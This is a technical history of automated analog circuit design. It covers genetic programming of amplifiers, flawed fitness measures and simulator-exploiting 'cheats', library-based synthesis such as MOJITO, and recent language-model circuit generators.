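Koza and colleagues say they left these checks out on purpose. They wanted to work with "clean hands", giving the program as little human knowledge about circuits as possible, so that a good result would be credited to genetic programming. They still consider this a fair way to demonstrate the method, but they call it "entirely irrelevant to a practicing engineer", who wants a working circuit and doesn't mind how much human help the program had.

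This defence works better for some omissions than for others. Giving the program a ready-made gain stage would have defeated the purpose of the demonstration, which was to show that the program could find one itself. But a limit on supply current contains no information about how to build an amplifier. It is part of the user's specification, like the target gain, which a person had to supply anyway.

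The admission concerns only the circuits in the population, and the chapter doesn't report how much current the published winners drew. It does report that all 11 of the group's full runs on six recently patented circuits produced a satisfactory solution. Those runs didn't remove circuits for drawing too much current, so "satisfactory" presumably means that the circuits met the requirements that the score measured.

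In June 2004, the group presented the same project at a conference in Seattle. In their slides, *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues (2004) concede that the earlier work contained "intention-reality disparities", but they give no examples. They also name an obstacle missing from the chapter's count, the layout of the chip and its parasitics (the unwanted capacitances and resistances that wires and neighbouring parts add to a circuit).

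### A head start for the search

The project's long-term target was the LM124, a commercial amplifier with a gain of 100 dB. Its published schematic has 13 transistors, two resistors, a capacitor and four current sources. The 2004 chapter reports on an easier first step, an amplifier with 40 dB of gain.

The program now severely penalized any circuit that lacked a necessary connection. It also checked the current from the positive and negative supplies and discarded circuits that drew too much.

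Every circuit started with a differential pair, in which two transistors share one steady current that divides between them according to the difference between their base voltages. The pair amplifies that difference and is largely unaffected by anything that acts on both transistors equally, such as a change in temperature. Most operational amplifiers use a differential pair as their input stage. The search had to evolve only the circuitry between the pair and the output.

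The search could also insert two-transistor sub-circuits, including current mirrors, voltage references and a level shifter, in one step. The group decided to limit resistor and capacitor values to a range of about three orders of magnitude instead of ten, because very large values take up too much area on a chip.

The slides include some evidence from Sripramong's thesis that ready-made parts help. One of his runs without a library of sub-circuits had tried 2 million circuits by generation 199 and apparently hadn't finished. Three runs with the library finished within 18 generations, after trying 80,000 to 95,000 circuits. Four runs are too few for a reliable ratio, but a difference of more than twenty times is unlikely to be luck alone.

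### Sixteen elements, five fixtures

The new fitness measure had 16 elements, while earlier ones in the field rarely had more than four. It needed five test fixtures, which are small arrangements of signal sources, resistors and capacitors around the candidate circuit.

| Fixture | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Signal at the non-inverting input | gain, bandwidth, phase margin |
| Signal at the inverting input | the same three |
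| The first two together | whether swapping the inputs inverts the output |
| No signal, 1 MΩ resistors | input bias current |
| No signal, direct feedback | offset voltage |
| Two signals, four probe points | initial 10 dB of gain, gain ratio, output swing, performance with two loads, offset voltage, and two comparisons of signal shape |

The sixteenth element is supply current, which the chapter doesn't assign to a fixture. Phase margin measures how far an amplifier is from oscillating when a user adds feedback. The NASA group's 85 dB amplifier would probably have had a poor phase margin.

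The shape comparisons use a quantity called the direction cosine:

$$c = \frac{\int d(t)\,g(t)\,dt}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

Here d is the difference between the two inputs, g is the amplified output, and the bars stand for the overall size of each signal. If the output has exactly the same shape as the input difference, c is 1, whatever the output's size. A human designer would hardly need this test, because any circuit a human proposes as an amplifier will amplify to some degree, while most circuits in an early generation don't amplify.

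The score gave a large reward for the first 10 dB of gain, to keep the search away from the bare wire and similar circuits. Koza and colleagues say even a single badly used transistor can provide this much gain, a factor of about three. They scaled the other elements of the score so that each would add 30,000 penalty points in the worst case likely to occur. For most elements, the penalty dropped to zero once the circuit met the specification, so further improvement did not change the score.

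That last rule avoids many arbitrary trade-offs, but it also removes any incentive to leave a margin. If the limit on input bias current is 80 nA, a circuit with 79 nA scores as well as one with 20 nA, although a slightly warmer or less perfect copy of the first might fail.

Koza and colleagues acknowledge that a real circuit might have to work from −40 to +105 °C, with a battery at 90% or 110% of its nominal voltage, and with parts that differ from their models. Engineers call each combination of extremes a corner, and each corner needs its own simulation. Four conditions with two extremes each give 16 corners. The 16 fitness elements, however, include only variations in the load.

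### Thirty milliamperes

The first run ended at generation 120. Its best circuit met every specification except supply current, which was 30 mA. The chapter doesn't give the limit, but a real LM124 chip draws about 0.7 mA in total for its four amplifiers.

Much of this current may flow through a single resistor, R1. It was part of a core that appeared in generation 17 and stayed for the rest of the run. The core connected R1, the differential pair, another transistor, the positive supply and the output. The schematic of the final circuit appears to give R1 as 521 Ω. If the full 15 V between the positive supply and an output near zero fell across R1, it would carry 28.8 mA. The rest of the amplifier would then have evolved for a hundred generations around a resistor that wasted nearly all the current.

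Why didn't the penalty for supply current remove it? The chapter doesn't print the formula, but a simple version shows the difficulty. For a current I above the limit L, let the total score be

$$F = E + w\,(I-L), \qquad w = \frac{30{,}000}{I_{\text{worst}}-L}$$

where E is the sum of all the other penalties and I_worst is the current that counts as the worst case. Suppose the limit is 1 mA, and that reducing the current from 30 mA to 1 mA would add 500 points to E, perhaps because the output could no longer drive the heavier load.

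| Assumed worst case | Price per milliampere | Penalty at 30 mA | Effect of the reduction on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 A | 3 points | 87 points | worse by 413 |
| 100 mA | 303 points | 8,788 points | better by 8,288 |

A worst case of 10 A makes the penalty per milliampere so small that the search will keep the 30 mA, though 10 A might look sensible because some random circuits draw absurd currents. The excess is removed only if the penalty per milliampere exceeds what the other elements gain from that milliampere.

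Even a heavy penalty on current may not reduce it, because the search changes a circuit in small steps. Making R1 larger on its own could upset the offset voltage and the output swing, so several parts might have to change together before the score improves. A low enough hard limit would have excluded the circuit. The group did cull circuits with excessive current, but the threshold must have been above 30 mA, because the winner survived.

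For the second run, the group used what it calls "an arguably more realistic worst-case scaling for supply current". The best circuit from that run met the supply-current specification and missed only the one for input bias current, which was 112 nA against a limit of 80 nA. This fits the explanation above, but with only one run of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

The remaining fault is much smaller but not trivial to fix. The input bias current of a bipolar amplifier is the base current of its input transistors, so reducing it to 80 nA with the same transistors means running them at 29% less current. Their transconductance also falls by 29%, which reduces gain and bandwidth. Koza and colleagues say that limits on offset voltage, supply current and bias current become harder to meet as the gain grows, and the LM124 has a thousand times the gain of the 40 dB amplifier.

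### Current sources that need no supply

The new score penalized current, but the new circuits contained a new idealized device, the current source. The schematic from the first run includes five, with values from 13.7 pA to 1.37 mA. They appear to be SPICE's built-in current sources, which deliver a fixed current at any voltage.

A current source on a data sheet stands for a few transistors. The LM124 schematic in the group's slides has sources of 4, 6, 50 and 100 µA. The real chip makes each one from transistors that stop working properly if the voltage across them gets too low. SPICE's ideal current source has no such limit, and it can supply energy. If it drives a current around a loop inside the amplifier, that current doesn't pass through the power supplies, so a penalty on supply current doesn't include it.

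Whether any of the five sources did this depends on how they were connected. Adding one of them, at 1.37 mA, let the amplifier drive both test loads, and adding another, at 951 µA, brought the input bias current below its limit. A real version of either source would take up some of the available voltage, draw its current from a supply and add its own capacitance. The amplifier might well still work with real sources, but the published results don't include a version that uses them.

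### "SPICE can lie"

The criticism from industry came a year later, from people on good terms with Koza's group. Trent McConaghy had worked for Analog Design Automation, a Canadian company that made design software, and had suggested the 2004 amplifier problem to the group. By 2005 he was at the Catholic University of Leuven, writing with Georges Gielen, and in their chapter they thank Koza and his four co-authors for discussions.

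McConaghy and Gielen, in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD*, call the evolved versions of patented circuits a remarkable success for artificial intelligence. They add that nobody in industry uses genetic programming to design topologies, and that engineers there would be very surprised to hear anyone call the problem solved.

One of their reasons is that "SPICE can lie", meaning that its device models can be wrong, it can fail to converge on a proper solution, and it may leave out important parasitics. The complaint applies to far more than default models, since even the models that chip designers use, with hundreds of parameters, have known defects such as abrupt transitions between operating regions.

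Suppose a model switches abruptly from one equation to another at a certain voltage, and the two equations give the same current there but different slopes. The gain of a stage depends on the slope, so the simulated gain jumps at that voltage, while the gain of a real transistor changes gradually. A search for a computational circuit that needs a sharp bend could use the bend at that voltage, which exists only in the model.

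Human designers know roughly where the models are bad and keep their transistors away from those regions. When someone draws an amplifier by hand, each transistor has a purpose that implies an operating region. McConaghy and Gielen call the resulting rules "whitebox constraints". For example, a MOS transistor that has to amplify might be required to stay in saturation by a margin of 50 mV. Software that only adjusts the sizes in a hand-drawn circuit can enforce such rules. An evolutionary search has no such rules to enforce, because nobody decided what each transistor was for. Current-flow analysis provides part of the missing check by looking at currents, but it can't distinguish a transistor that is outside saturation by mistake from one deliberately used as a resistor.

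A hand-designed topology also protects a circuit against manufacturing variation. According to McConaghy and Gielen, properties on a chip typically differ by 10 to 20% from one chip or production run to another, but by only 1 to 2% between neighbouring parts. Designers therefore make gain and current depend on the ratio of two similar parts rather than on the absolute value of one. If R1 in the 40 dB amplifier works as suggested above, its current depends on its absolute resistance, and a resistance 20% too high or too low would change that current to 24 or 36 mA.

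### Cheats

McConaghy and Gielen call a design a "cheat" if it measures well but is useless on inspection. Their example is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors. The user notices the problem, adds a limit on the ratio of width to length, and runs the search again, but may then find a different cheat.

They expect more cheats from a search that invents topologies than from one that adjusts sizes, because it has vastly more circuits to choose from and more ways to reach those that SPICE simulates incorrectly. The argument is convincing, and it also applies to missing penalties. The designer of a fixed amplifier has usually kept the current within reasonable limits, whereas an open-ended search can connect a transistor directly across the supply.

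Researchers who evolve circuits on reprogrammable chips can tolerate some odd designs because a failure sets them back only a few seconds. Failure is much more serious for a manufacturer. McConaghy and Gielen put the cost of the masks for making a chip at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and say the lost time on the market does even more harm. An unfamiliar topology makes an expensive second attempt more likely, so engineers prefer one that has already worked in several generations of chips. They also want an explanation and formulas for how a new circuit works, which an evolved netlist doesn't provide.

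### One hundred and fifty-two years

To show what a thorough evaluation would cost, McConaghy and Gielen start with 100 million candidate designs, which they consider typical for the harder problems. The program tests each design at eight corners. At every corner it also simulates ten random samples of manufacturing variation. Each simulation takes one minute on a 1 GHz computer, or ten minutes if it includes the effects of layout, and 1,000 computers share the work:

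$$\frac{10^8 \times 8 \times 10 \times 10\ \text{minutes}}{1{,}000} = 8\times 10^7\ \text{minutes} \approx 152\ \text{years}$$

Without the factor of ten for layout, the estimate would be 15 years. Some of the other figures understate the time needed. McConaghy and Gielen call ten samples optimistic, and a design that fails on one chip in five would still pass all ten about one time in nine. They also say larger circuits could take 6 to 600 times longer to simulate.

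This estimate assumes brute force, though, as they make clear. Most candidates would fail a single simulation under normal conditions, so they don't need the other 79. If the program gave every candidate one quick test and sent only the best 1% through the full set with layout effects, the same 1,000 computers would need about 1.7 years. That is still too long for an engineer with a deadline, but it is almost ninety times faster.

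Faster computers would help too. If speed doubled every 18 months, the 152 years of computing would shrink to one month after about 16 years. McConaghy and Gielen doubt that this would be enough, because smaller transistors bring new effects that need simulating. Modeling one of them, noise that travels through the silicon under the circuit, took 30 minutes on four processors, or 120 times the one minute in their estimate. Lower supply voltages also rule out some established circuits, such as the cascode. They call analog design an "Anti-Mooreware" problem because it gets harder as chips improve.

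The estimate barely covers supply current or heat, because checking them adds almost no computing time. The extra simulations also wouldn't reveal errors in SPICE's equations. If those equations are faulty, all 80 simulations will give the same false result, and the circuit will look more trustworthy than before.

McConaghy and Gielen nevertheless consider the problem "still approachable" with genetic programming, and describe the remaining work as algorithm engineering. They suggest speeding up the search, reducing the number of simulations needed for corners and manufacturing variation, and using more knowledge about circuits. They also think genetic programming can be useful sooner for other tasks, such as finding readable formulas that predict the performance of an existing circuit design.

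### A verdict without a test bench

McConaghy and Gielen write that most of the earlier research "did not have a very thorough model of the problem" compared with commercial sizing tools. They cite Koza's books, Lohn and Colombano, Zebulum and his colleagues, and Sripramong and Toumazou as examples.

McConaghy and Gielen apply one judgement to very different work. Koza's 96 dB run did not penalize current, while Zebulum's and Sripramong's fitness measures included power dissipation. The criticism can still apply to all of them, because McConaghy and Gielen see the lack of a good model of manufacturing variation as the biggest deficiency of evolutionary methods. But they don't discuss the cases individually, so a reader can't tell how bad they thought each one was.

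They are kinder to the 2004 project, which they credit with corners for environmental conditions and, very roughly, for manufacturing variation. This seems too generous, since the only corners among its 16 fitness elements are for the load.

McConaghy and Gielen argue from experience. They had helped to bring analog design software into industrial use and knew what engineers asked for and how searches went wrong in practice, so they are good witnesses on why companies weren't buying. They were not neutral, though, because they treat tools for sizing circuits with fixed topologies as the standard, and Synopsys, which had bought McConaghy's former employer, sold one. They also don't report simulating or building any of the circuits they criticize, and they don't say which circuit had the long, narrow transistors.

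Koza and colleagues had better evidence about what their own programs had checked. Mydlowec and Koza had already admitted in 2000 that steady-voltage tests could pass computational circuits that failed when voltages changed over time. But the 2004 chapter doesn't report the supply currents of the earlier winning circuits, which would have taken the group very little time.

No known publication describes anyone outside Koza's group re-simulating or building his 1996–2003 amplifiers and computational circuits. In an overview from Heidelberg, Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel note that all the software-based searches they describe, including Koza's, used SPICE to judge the candidates. The suspicion that Koza's circuits would fail if built therefore rests on calculation and engineering judgement. The calculation is strong for some of them, such as the 96 dB amplifier with its unmatched transistors.

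Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory came closest to a direct test, though with different circuits. *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture* describes a chip with eight MOS transistors and 24 programmable switches, and a SPICE simulation of the same arrangement. The team evolved circuits whose output current follows a bell-shaped curve as the input voltage rises. Several circuits met the requirements in simulation, but only a fraction of those worked on the chip. Circuits that evolved on one chip also worked on others.

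Some of the simulated solutions show how this can happen, because they contained transistors whose gates connected only to open switches. An open switch still leaks a little, with a resistance of megaohms or gigaohms, and in SPICE that leakage was enough to set the gate voltage. Such a circuit depends on the simulated leakage being right, which is hard to achieve with a switch model. The result is good evidence that a search will use whatever the simulator allows, even in a circuit of eight transistors. It doesn't provide a failure rate for Koza's circuits, which had no such switches.

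Stoica and colleagues also say that the earlier simulated work was done as a proof of concept, "without concern for a physical implementation". They point out that anyone could in principle test those designs by building them from separate components.

Parish made a more indirect argument in 2010. He described the many academic attempts at automatic analog design as having "at best limited success", and took the lack of mature commercial tools as a strong sign that all the methods fell short somewhere. But commercial adoption is a slow and crude test of these methods. On McConaghy and Gielen's account, companies would have avoided even good evolved amplifiers if nobody could explain them.

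## 2006 to 2026: trusted building blocks, foundry models and learned circuit generators

McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2007) introduced a search program called MOJITO in *Simultaneous Multi-Topology Multi-Objective Sizing Across Thousands of Analog Circuit Topologies*, two years after McConaghy and Gielen described the cheats. MOJITO builds operational amplifiers only from sub-circuits that designers already trust, which leaves little room for those cheats. This approach is close to the opposite of Koza's "clean hands".

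### A library instead of a parts bin

*Trustworthy structural synthesis and expert knowledge extraction* (McConaghy, 2013), a US patent, describes how the library works. An atomic block is a single part, such as a resistor, capacitor or MOS transistor. A compound block joins smaller blocks in a fixed way. A flexible block has a setting that picks one of several alternatives, so the same position in an amplifier might hold either an n-channel or a p-channel transistor.

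The number of possible circuits doubles with each independent choice between two options, so seventeen such choices give 131,072 circuits. The 2007 version of MOJITO searched 3,528 one-stage and two-stage amplifiers. *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) reports a search across more than 100,000.

When the program breeds two amplifiers, it finds a block that both contain, such as the input stage, and swaps that block's settings between them. The offspring is always another amplifier from the library. The search can't put a transistor straight across the supply unless a block includes that connection, so it spends no time on such circuits. McConaghy and colleagues say the 2011 system runs orders of magnitude faster than open-ended searches and returns circuits that are "trustworthy by construction".

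MOJITO still uses SPICE to calculate performance. *Trustworthy Topology Synthesis* (2009), a book chapter on the algorithm, justifies this by SPICE's accuracy, its industrial relevance and the ease of moving to a new chip process. The user supplies the model files for that process, so the library does not correct a bad device model. It does limit the search to circuits whose behavior designers can check against experience.

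### Operating regions and power

McConaghy and Gielen complained in 2005 that evolved transistors have no stated purpose. A transistor in a building block does have one. The input transistors of a differential pair, for example, have to amplify, so a program can require them to stay in saturation in every amplifier that contains the pair. It can apply a different rule to a transistor that serves as a resistor.

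The patent describes a procedure called multi-gate constraint satisfaction, which quickly finds reasonable component sizes for the starting circuits. In this type of procedure, a candidate must pass one set of constraints before the program tests it against the next, and operating-region rules are a natural choice for an early set. Suppose a quick calculation takes a millisecond and rejects 99 of 100 candidates, while a SPICE simulation takes a second. Screening 1,000 candidates then takes 11 seconds, compared with nearly 17 minutes to simulate them all.

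Building a circuit from trusted blocks doesn't keep its supply current low. A current mirror is the same trusted block at 10 µA and at 10 mA, and a two-stage amplifier with excessively wide transistors still has a textbook topology. The search therefore has to optimize power too.

MOJITO looks for Pareto-optimal designs instead of combining the objectives into a weighted sum. A design is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If one amplifier has slightly less gain than another but uses much less power, MOJITO keeps both and the user chooses between them. This avoids the problem in Koza's 96 dB run, where someone had to decide in advance how many units of gain should offset a volt of bias. High-power designs can still appear in the results, but the user can see what improvement the extra power provides.

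The method becomes less selective as objectives are added. For two random designs with m independent objectives, the chance that one beats the other on all of them is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m = 2^{\,1-m}$$

With two objectives this is one in two, and with eight it is one in 128. Almost every candidate is then Pareto-optimal, so there is little basis for selecting one over another. McConaghy's patent therefore adds a scheme that ranks designs within the Pareto-optimal set.

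A later version, MOJITO-R, includes manufacturing variation. According to *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits*, its search trades off power, area, performance and yield (the share of manufactured chips that meet the specification). It runs at several levels of difficulty at once, with harder levels testing each circuit at more process corners. Weak candidates don't have to be tested at every corner, which shortens the search compared with the brute-force estimate of 152 years. A validation run returned 78,643 Pareto-optimal designs with 982 topologies, an average of about 80 sets of component sizes per topology.

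An engineer can't practically read through 78,643 amplifiers, so the patent includes methods for analyzing the results. One extracts a decision tree that leads from a specification to a suitable topology, and another estimates which component sizes most affect a given measure of performance. These methods also address the complaint that evolved netlists come without explanations.

### What the library gives up

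In his patent, McConaghy grades earlier systems and his own on five abilities. One, "new function", means the user can give the system an unfamiliar task just by changing the tests. Another, "variety", means the system has enough topologies to suit different specifications.

| System | New function | New structure | Trustworthy | Variety | Reasonable computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koza's group; Lohn and Colombano | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
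| Sripramong and Toumazou | yes | yes | no | yes | borderline |
| Kruiskamp and Leenaerts | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| MOJITO | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| MOJITO with tracked novelty | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The inventor assigned these grades himself, in a document that argues for his invention, but he was candid in giving MOJITO two entries of "no". MOJITO can choose and size an operational amplifier, but it can't produce a cube root circuit unless somebody first builds a library for one. Koza's group could switch from amplifiers to cube root circuits without such a library.

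The version in the last row can add new structure to a trusted design. It records each departure from the library and rewards a new circuit only if the departure improves performance. A designer can then inspect one unfamiliar connection instead of a whole unfamiliar amplifier. This seems a good compromise, although the measured improvement could still come from an error in the device model.

McConaghy is less convinced by rules that screen open-ended searches. He writes in his patent that older evolutionary systems tend to "exploit missing goals", and that adding checks on current to prevent this is tedious and doesn't guarantee a trustworthy circuit. This is a fair criticism of a list of checks that grows after each bad result, but less so of Sripramong and Toumazou's rules, which apply to every topology and don't need rewriting for each new fault.

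*Automated Constraint-driven Topology Synthesis for Analog Circuits* (Mitea, Meissner and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that falls between the two. It combines basic blocks from a library but uses generic electrical rules to determine which combinations are acceptable, so it can produce unusual circuits as well as familiar ones.

The patent also describes a method closely related to the iterative corrections that Streeter, Keane and Koza used in 2002. In the patent, each correction is a small circuit from a library, and the program scales the circuit's output by a factor called the learning rate before adding it to the sum. McConaghy's examples include a three-bit analog-to-digital converter and a circuit that computes a sine function.

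He aims to use the smallest possible transistors despite their variation. If 100 circuits contribute equally to the output and have independent random errors of 10%, the error of the sum is about 1%. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the circuits share, such as the effect of a warmer chip. And 100 circuits draw 100 times the current of one, so the method needs a limit on power at least as much as a conventional search does.

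### When the fast simulator was wrong

McConaghy's group made the search small enough to simulate candidates in SPICE. Žaloudek and Sekanina's 2008 paper *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator* also restricted the search, but used a much cruder simulator and checked the successful circuits in SPICE afterwards. The circuits were digital, so their outputs only had to be recognizable as 0 or 1. The experiment is still relevant to amplifiers because it measured how often circuits that work in a simple model also work in a better one.

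The fast simulator assigns each connection point one of six levels (strong 1, weak 1, strong 0, weak 0, disconnected or undefined) and does not calculate numerical voltages or currents. It traces the supply voltage through every transistor that is switched on, then does the same from ground. An n-channel transistor weakens a 1 that passes through it, because it begins to switch off when the voltage on the far side gets within about a threshold voltage of its gate voltage. A p-channel transistor weakens a 0 for the same reason.

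If a 1 and a 0 meet, the simulator treats this as a short circuit and marks the output as undefined, and the candidate loses half a point. This provides a very crude check on supply current without extra computation.

Žaloudek and Sekanina also forbade connections that an experienced designer would avoid. The search couldn't connect a p-channel transistor to ground or an n-channel one to the supply, and it could connect transistor gates only to the circuit's inputs. They hoped an imperfect simulator would be good enough with these restrictions. The simulator was about 209 times faster than SPICE on a four-input gate.

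The simplest gates evolved in every run, and a two-input XOR gate also worked in detailed SPICE tests, driving up to ten other gates with input signals as short as 1.5 nanoseconds. The SPICE tests used a Level 8 transistor model from the BSIM3 family. The results for larger circuits were much worse.

| Circuit | Transistor limit | Runs | Passed fast simulator | Also passed SPICE | Share that survived |
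|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable NAND/NOR | 10 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 33% |
| Two-input multiplexer | 15 | 100 | 100 | 49 | 49% |
| Two-input multiplexer | 8 | 100 | 95 | 19 | 20% |
| One-bit adder | 30 | 20 | 17 | 4 | 24% |
| One-bit adder | 25 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| One-bit adder | 23 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| One-bit adder | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The counts come from published percentages, assuming the SPICE column gives a share of all runs. The 5% for the 25-transistor adder fits only that reading, because 5% of 20 runs is one run, while 5% of eight circuits is less than half a circuit.

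Most of the failures were small, with 55 of the 100 NAND/NOR circuits giving the wrong output in SPICE for only one of the eight input combinations. Žaloudek and Sekanina explain that some outputs were severely degraded because their simulator leaves out the more elaborate physical characteristics of transistors. One NAND/NOR circuit that worked in SPICE used 10 transistors, four fewer than the version built from standard gates.

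The survival rate also fell as the transistor limit got tighter. There are too few adder circuits to prove much, but the multiplexer's fall from 49% to 20% is unlikely to be chance. This may be because a tighter limit excludes many sound circuits, so unsound circuits that happen to pass simulation make up a larger share of those that remain. If so, penalizing size in a search with a poor model can make the winning circuits less reliable, as penalizing current can when the model is the square law.

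These rates don't transfer to analog circuits, and SPICE is itself a model. But the check required only one careful validation per winning circuit, and it exposed failures in circuits that had received perfect scores in the search.

### Evolution without a library

Other researchers continued to evolve analog circuits from individual parts. In *A novel tree-based representation for evolving analog circuits*, Shi, Minku and Yao (2022) list the usual ways to handle candidates with short circuits or unconnected terminals: discard them, keep them with a penalty, or repair them by deleting or reconnecting the loose ends. Discarding is the simplest, but Shi and colleagues point out that it may limit the variety of the first generation.

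Their own program evolved a pulse generator that uses memristors, devices whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. Based on simulations, they report that it is more compact and energy-efficient than existing hand-made designs. Energy efficiency had become a selling point for an evolved circuit, but the comparison depends on how well the simulator represents memristors, which are still an emerging technology.

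*Analog Flat-Level Circuit Synthesis With Genetic Algorithms* (Campilho-Gomes, Tavares and Goes, 2024) mentions an amplifier that Yuan and He evolved in 2010. It dissipated 9.34 W, more than the NASA group's 8-watt amplifier, and had a gain of 63.16 dB and an output bias of 5.04 V. If Yuan and He also used a 10 Ω load and a 15 V supply, the load current alone would account for 7.56 W.

Campilho-Gomes and colleagues wanted to find out whether a genetic algorithm could still design amplifiers without any ready-made blocks. Their program adds, removes and resizes single transistors and resistors, and ngspice, an open-source version of SPICE, simulates every candidate. A higher score is better. The program multiplies several factors between 0 and 1, most of which have the form

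$$f_i = 1-\exp\left[-\frac{1}{w_i}\left(\frac{\text{desired}_i}{\text{achieved}_i}\right)^{k}\right]$$

where k is 1 for a quantity that should be small, such as power, and −1 for one that should be large, such as gain. The weight w_i sets how strict the factor is.

A product prevents some of the bad trade-offs that a sum allows. With a weight of 0.2 for power, an amplifier that draws exactly the permitted power gets a factor of 0.99, and one that draws ten times as much gets 0.39. No other factor can exceed 1, so the second amplifier can't score above 0.39, however much gain it has. But the user still has to choose sensible weights, because with a weight of 0.01 a circuit could draw about twenty times the permitted power before losing even 1% of its score.

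### Output bias again

*Automated Flat Circuit-Level Topology Generation* (Campilho Gomes, 2024), the thesis behind this work, contains both of the old faults, along with some repairs. Campilho Gomes used SPICE's Level 1 model, a simple square law, for most of his amplifiers because the more realistic BSIM3 took far too long. He found that the Level 1 default parameters often gave unrealistic results even at the operating point of a simple circuit. One reason is that they make n-channel and p-channel transistors equally strong.

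He replaced the default strength and threshold voltage and set LAMBDA to 0.04 per volt, which corresponds to an Early voltage of 25 V. The operating points then came closer to those from BSIM3. He cautions that this doesn't guarantee similar results in any other analysis.

The first 32 dB amplifier he evolved this way had an output bias of −3.34 V on ±5 V supplies. The score did not penalize output bias, but for a 38 dB amplifier he added a small penalty, and the output bias was −0.95 V. He kept the weight low because preliminary runs suggested that the penalty could badly disrupt the search. He says that only further tests could show how much it contributed to the improvement.

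Campilho Gomes also deals with transistor gates that are not properly connected, a problem that had caused misleading simulation results at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. His program connects such a gate through a very large resistor to an artificial noise source. If the circuit depends on a voltage that nothing firmly sets, the noise disturbs the output and the circuit's score falls. He developed this method mainly for digital circuits and calls it very effective.

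### Five transistors in a 130 nm process

Campilho Gomes's first 77 runs for his best amplifier failed. The 78th produced a circuit with a gain of 35 dB and a gain-bandwidth product of 22 MHz on ±5 V supplies. The program then started further runs from that circuit, lowered the supply voltage in steps to ±0.8 V, and switched to a BSIM3 model with parameters close to those of a 130 nm process.

The topology search therefore used a simple model, and only the refinement used BSIM3. This approach resembles Fujii's. Campilho Gomes identifies the simple model as Level 3, an intermediate SPICE model, in his account of the amplifier, but as Level 1 in his conclusions.

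The finished circuit has five transistors and no other parts. He evaluated it in Spectre, a commercial simulator that chip designers commonly use, with a standard 130 nm process model. With a 10 pF load, the gain was 102 and the gain-bandwidth product 70 MHz. The published figure of merit is 1,436 MHz·pF/mW, which is the gain-bandwidth product multiplied by the load capacitance and divided by the power. The implied power is

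$$P=\frac{70\ \text{MHz}\times 10\ \text{pF}}{1{,}436\ \text{MHz·pF/mW}}\approx 0.49\ \text{mW}$$

According to the supply currents in the thesis, the amplifier draws 243.6 µA from each 0.8 V supply, which gives a lower power of 0.39 mW. With two 1 V supplies, the same current would give 0.487 mW and exactly the published figure of merit, 1,436. Campilho Gomes probably used 1 V by mistake, perhaps from an earlier step in the voltage reduction. At 0.39 mW the figure of merit would be about 1,795, so the published value understates the amplifier's performance.

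The result is physically plausible. If the output stage provides all the gain, a gain-bandwidth product of 70 MHz with 10 pF requires a transconductance of 4.4 mS. Dividing that by the supply current gives 18 per volt, well below the real transistor's limit of about 28. The Level 1 model lacks that limit, so the Spectre result is much better evidence than the same numbers from Level 1 would have been.

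Campilho Gomes publishes the Spectre figures for the final circuit but not the corresponding ngspice figures. His results therefore show that the amplifier works in the second simulator, but not how much its performance changed between simulators. The change may have been small, since the search had finished with a model close to the 130 nm process.

He limited the supply current but didn't try to minimize it, and he says transistor area was the only specification the search really optimized. Reducing area may also have saved power, because the transistors all have the same length, so a smaller area means narrower transistors, which usually pass less current. In the 32 dB amplifier, power fell when the program reduced the area. An area penalty doesn't restrict current through a small resistor, but the limit on supply current does.

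The main omission is manufacturing variation. To save time, the team left out layout effects and Monte Carlo analysis, which simulates many copies of a circuit with random differences between them. The thesis reports a distortion of 0.67% for a 1 mV input signal with an offset of −6 mV. At a gain of 102, that offset moves the output by 0.61 V, presumably to bring it near the middle of its range. If the input transistor's threshold voltage were off by 20 mV and nothing compensated, the output would have to move by 2 V, more than the entire supply voltage. Monte Carlo analysis or simulations at a few process corners would show whether the amplifier needs feedback or a different bias arrangement to tolerate such variation.

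Campilho Gomes suggests, but didn't test, a safeguard against bad models that takes less computation than using BSIM3 every time. The program would use the simple, fast model for most simulations and occasionally repeat one with BSIM3. If the two results differed substantially, the circuit would get a low score, which would steer the search away from circuits that depend on errors in the simple model. The repeated tests would have to be frequent enough to detect such a circuit before it spread through the population.

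### Circuits from language models

By the mid-2020s, researchers were also using language models to propose circuits. *AnalogToBi* (2026) sorts earlier methods into four classes. Topology search picks from a set of circuits that people have prepared. In topology refinement, a user supplies a circuit as text, such as a SPICE netlist, and a language model repeatedly revises it based on simulation results. Behavior-level generation typically produces an arrangement of idealized stages that someone still has to turn into transistor circuits. Device-level generation produces the individual parts and their connections.

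*AnalogToBi* is a learned circuit generator. It represents a circuit as a graph and uses a grammar to restrict what the model can generate at each step. MOJITO's grammar instead describes ways to combine trusted blocks. A grammar for individual devices can ensure, for instance, that every transistor has all its terminals connected, but that alone doesn't ensure that two transistors in series are sized for the same current.

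According to *AnalogToBi*, the refinement methods depend heavily on the first circuit, which limits how far they can explore new structures. A good starting circuit still helps an engineer who wants a working amplifier, because it gives the transistors recognizable functions, much as MOJITO's blocks do. However, a language model can change those functions when it revises the circuit.

In *LaMAGIC2*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to generate topologies directly from numerical specifications. They shortened the text description of a circuit so that its length grows linearly with circuit size instead of quadratically, and improved how the model handles numbers. With a tight tolerance of 0.01, the success rate was 34% higher than an earlier method's.

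A generator of this type can target only the quantities in its specification, which may not include supply current. Its training circuits may help keep the current low, because human designers rarely publish amplifiers that draw amperes at rest, but they constrain it less than an explicit limit would.

*AaLLM* (2026) goes from a specification to a finished netlist with component sizes. It retrieves design knowledge from a collection of documents and uses three language-model agents to size the components. A Designer proposes values, a Critic examines them, and an Evaluator settles disagreements. The reported running time is 40 times shorter than with existing approaches.

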